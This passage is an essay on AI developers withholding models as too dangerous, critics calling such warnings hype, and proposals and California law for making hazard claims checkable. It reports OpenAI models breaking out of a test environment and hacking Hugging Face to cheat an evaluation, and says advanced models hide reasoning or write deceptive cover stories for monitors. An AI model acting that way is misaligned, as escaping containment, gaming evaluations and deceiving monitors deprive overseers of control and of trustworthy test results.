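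Real companies are divided in similar ways. Google's reviewers and its senior leaders disagreed over Bard, and Altman admitted in 2025 that some of his colleagues disagreed with him about open weights. In November 2026, Mills found that some insiders thought the problem of controlling the newest models was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. If one of these companies later releases such a model, the release will show that the worried employees lost the argument, not that they were pretending.

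### What people remember

When a developer releases a model it once withheld, journalists can report the release as well as the earlier warning, and critics can compare the two. They have only the warning if the model stays withheld. Articles about Claude Mythos still mention GPT-2 seven years later, but they rarely mention VALL-E 2 or Meta's Voicebox, which their developers appear never to have released.

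People overestimate how often warnings end in a release if they remember reversals better than cases where the developer kept withholding. Suppose developers have issued 20 warnings and reversed 12 of them. If people remember 11 of the 12 reversals but only one of the other eight cases, the reversal rate among the cases they remember is 92%, compared with a true rate of 60%.

The thirteen cases in the table are not a fair sample either, because each developer said something in public. Nobody can list the models and findings that companies withheld without saying so. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had withheld the first Claude only because it later released the model and explained the delay. If Anthropic had abandoned the project, they might never have found out.

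Critics can also cite predictions selectively. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, dismisses warnings from AI researchers partly by citing other failed forecasts from the technology industry. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk promised a man on Mars within ten years. Both men were boasting about progress, not warning of danger, and a list of forecasts chosen because they failed cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

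Some of the harms the industry warned about have happened, although Jones writes that none has. Criminals cloned voices, and users made sexual images of real people on a large scale. There has even been a small case of loss of control. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

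### Danger as advertising

Jones calls the developers' warnings "criti-hype" and describes them as self-promotion disguised as self-criticism. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims but presents the promised benefits as threats. For example, a critic who warns that a product can control people's minds reinforces the claim that it works, and may distract readers from real but duller problems. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists rather than developers.

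Warnings about danger plausibly help to sell AI, because only a powerful tool can be very dangerous, and customers and investors pay for power. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell the technology whether or not anyone intends them to.

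Serazio also accepts that the risks can be real. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, insisted that his warning about AI was not a marketing stunt, Serazio replied that a warning can be alarmist and advertising at once. A company can profit from warning about a danger even if the danger is real. For example, Anthropic wrote in its post of 2 June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities to meet the coming threat. If that was true, it was useful advice to defenders, and it also described a very large market.

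Vinsel's argument explains why a company might be glad to give a warning, but it does little to show that a particular warning is false. Sincere and insincere companies both get publicity from their warnings, so the publicity is weak evidence of whether a company is sincere. A warning that hurt the company more than it helped would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt that fear sells to everyone. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and empowerment to entrepreneurs. Other advertisements offer help with organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Companies apparently prefer to make AI look friendly in their advertising, and Serazio notes that the technology is deeply unpopular. Talk of danger may still impress investors, who can expect profits from a product without liking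 it.

Warnings can also harm the company that issues them. The Winnipeg Free Press reported that US officials had grown more worried about such models since Anthropic described what Mythos could do. In June, they ordered controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak, so the April warning was at most part of the reason, and Anthropic may not have foreseen such an order. But any company now considering advertising its model as a weapon can see that the government recently treated a model as one.

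Jones's demand for evidence is a better objection. He complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would destroy humanity, and that journalists repeat round-number probabilities of extinction without questioning them. This is a fair complaint about a general forecast, but it is much weaker against the warning about Mythos Preview, because a government institute tested the model and watched it break into a simulated company network.

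### Whether reversals cost later warnings their credibility

If people conclude from reversals that developers invent dangers, they may ignore a true warning later. No published survey or experiment seems to have compared people's trust before and after a reversal. The closest thing to a test is how people reacted to the warnings of November 2026, which came five months after Anthropic released Fable 5.

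Liu Xiaojie reported that part of the public dismissed talk of models too powerful to release as self-promotion. Jones had already argued in October that repeated alarms leave people suspicious and unsure what to believe, but he offered no data and was writing more about failed predictions than about withheld models.

Many politically active readers instead believed the warning and used it to criticize the companies. Raw Story collected responses from the day the news broke. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put the matter off until the next year. The Tennessee Holler, a progressive outlet, asked in effect why society kept giving the companies power and money if their products were too dangerous to release. This is a narrow sample, mostly Democrats and progressives chosen by an American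 news site.

Gary Marcus is a more telling case, because he had treated Anthropic's June release as a cycle of scare and hype. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026), he allowed that some of the November talk might be public relations but thought that some of it reflected "genuine fear". He asked companies to take agents with internet access off the market until they had adequate safety solutions. The earlier reversal evidently hadn't stopped him from taking warnings seriously. However, he has argued since 2022 that language models are reckless and hard to control, so this warning agreed with what he already thought. He was less impressed by the claim that models are too *powerful*, a word he called vague.

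Government officials also took the danger seriously after Fable 5's release. Within three days they acted as though the model might be as dangerous as Anthropic had said in April, while Anthropic was assuring them that its safeguards worked. The reversal seems to have made these officials doubt Anthropic's reassurance more than its warning. They may have been wrong. Alex Stamos, the Stanford security expert, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research behind the order and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to Winnipeg Free Press. His opinion gives Anthropic's defence support from outside the company, although he also works for a firm that sells AI security.

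The source of a warning also matters. The April warning came from the company, which had a product to sell, while the November warning came from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who spoke anonymously to a reporter. Some of them accused the executives of being out of touch. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's management after June has no reason to distrust employees who share that view, and may have reason to listen to them. The employees may own shares, but a report that their companies' best models cannot be released is unlikely to raise the share price.

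The November reports are much harder to check than the April announcement because they include no test results, model names or conditions. The companies' own statements were milder. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. If either company releases a more powerful model in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether it is one the employees feared.

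### Making a hazard claim that others can check

A developer can make its claim of danger much easier to judge by saying, when it withholds a model, what would lead it to release the model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic could have promised to keep Mythos Preview among its partners until either an outside institute spent 500 expert hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, or a public model matched Mythos Preview on a named test of writing exploits. The 500-hour figure is invented, but such a promise would have let readers see in June whether better safeguards or a rival model had justified the release. Instead, Anthropic cited its safeguards at the launch and added the comparison with rivals three days later.

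Announcing release conditions in advance has drawbacks. Developers may tune a safeguard to the announced test, and a threshold that seems sensible in April may look foolish by June. A company can fix a bad threshold by publicly changing it and explaining why before the release. But stating a condition makes secrecy easier to accept. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, wrote "I can live with that" after reading Anthropic's April conditions.

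An expiry date helps when nobody can specify a good condition for release. When the date arrives, the developer should have to renew its claim with current evidence or drop it. People who find software flaws normally publish them after a fixed period, but a date should not always trigger publication, since a dangerous finding about a pathogen may be just as dangerous a year later. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy again in six months. If it had set such dates for GPT-3, it would by now have had to explain why it still keeps the weights secret.

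Outside testers should run the same tests on the model when the developer withholds it and again when the developer releases it. The first result shows whether the hazard was real, and the difference between the two shows how much of it the safeguards removed. But testing may become less reliable. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Such a model could look safer in tests than it is, so testers would need access to more than its answers. If the evidence is too dangerous to share, the developer can at least publish a hash of it so that others can later confirm that it existed.

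California law already requires some of this. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and, when they deploy a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact passages where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the concerns behind it permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

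The rule is directly relevant to pretexts because it lists trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for withholding. A developer that hides a training method from competitors should cite trade secrets. If it cites public safety instead, that claim can be checked against the original for years afterwards. Most of the releases in the table came within three years of the decision to withhold, so keeping the original for five years would usually be long enough.

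But the rule covers only the documents that developers publish to comply with the law, not the models, weights or research findings they withhold. It does not require anyone to publish the original after the five years. A developer could also use the exception for concerns that justify a redaction to explain very little. And the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer falls outside the definition. The California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

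Another provision forbids frontier developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. The wording does not distinguish between understating a danger and overstating it, so inventing a hazard could break the law. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely made a claim without reasonable grounds would not be exempt. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, largely unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks by the model, or loss of control. OpenAI's concerns about fake news in 2019 would have fallen far short of this definition.

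The law also covers models that only the company can use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. Employees responsible for safety can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities, and the company may not punish them for it. If a company tells the public that a model is too dangerous to release, the state may hold a dated account of what the company thought at the time. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so if that account contradicted the company's public claim, the public would probably find out only if the state acted on it.
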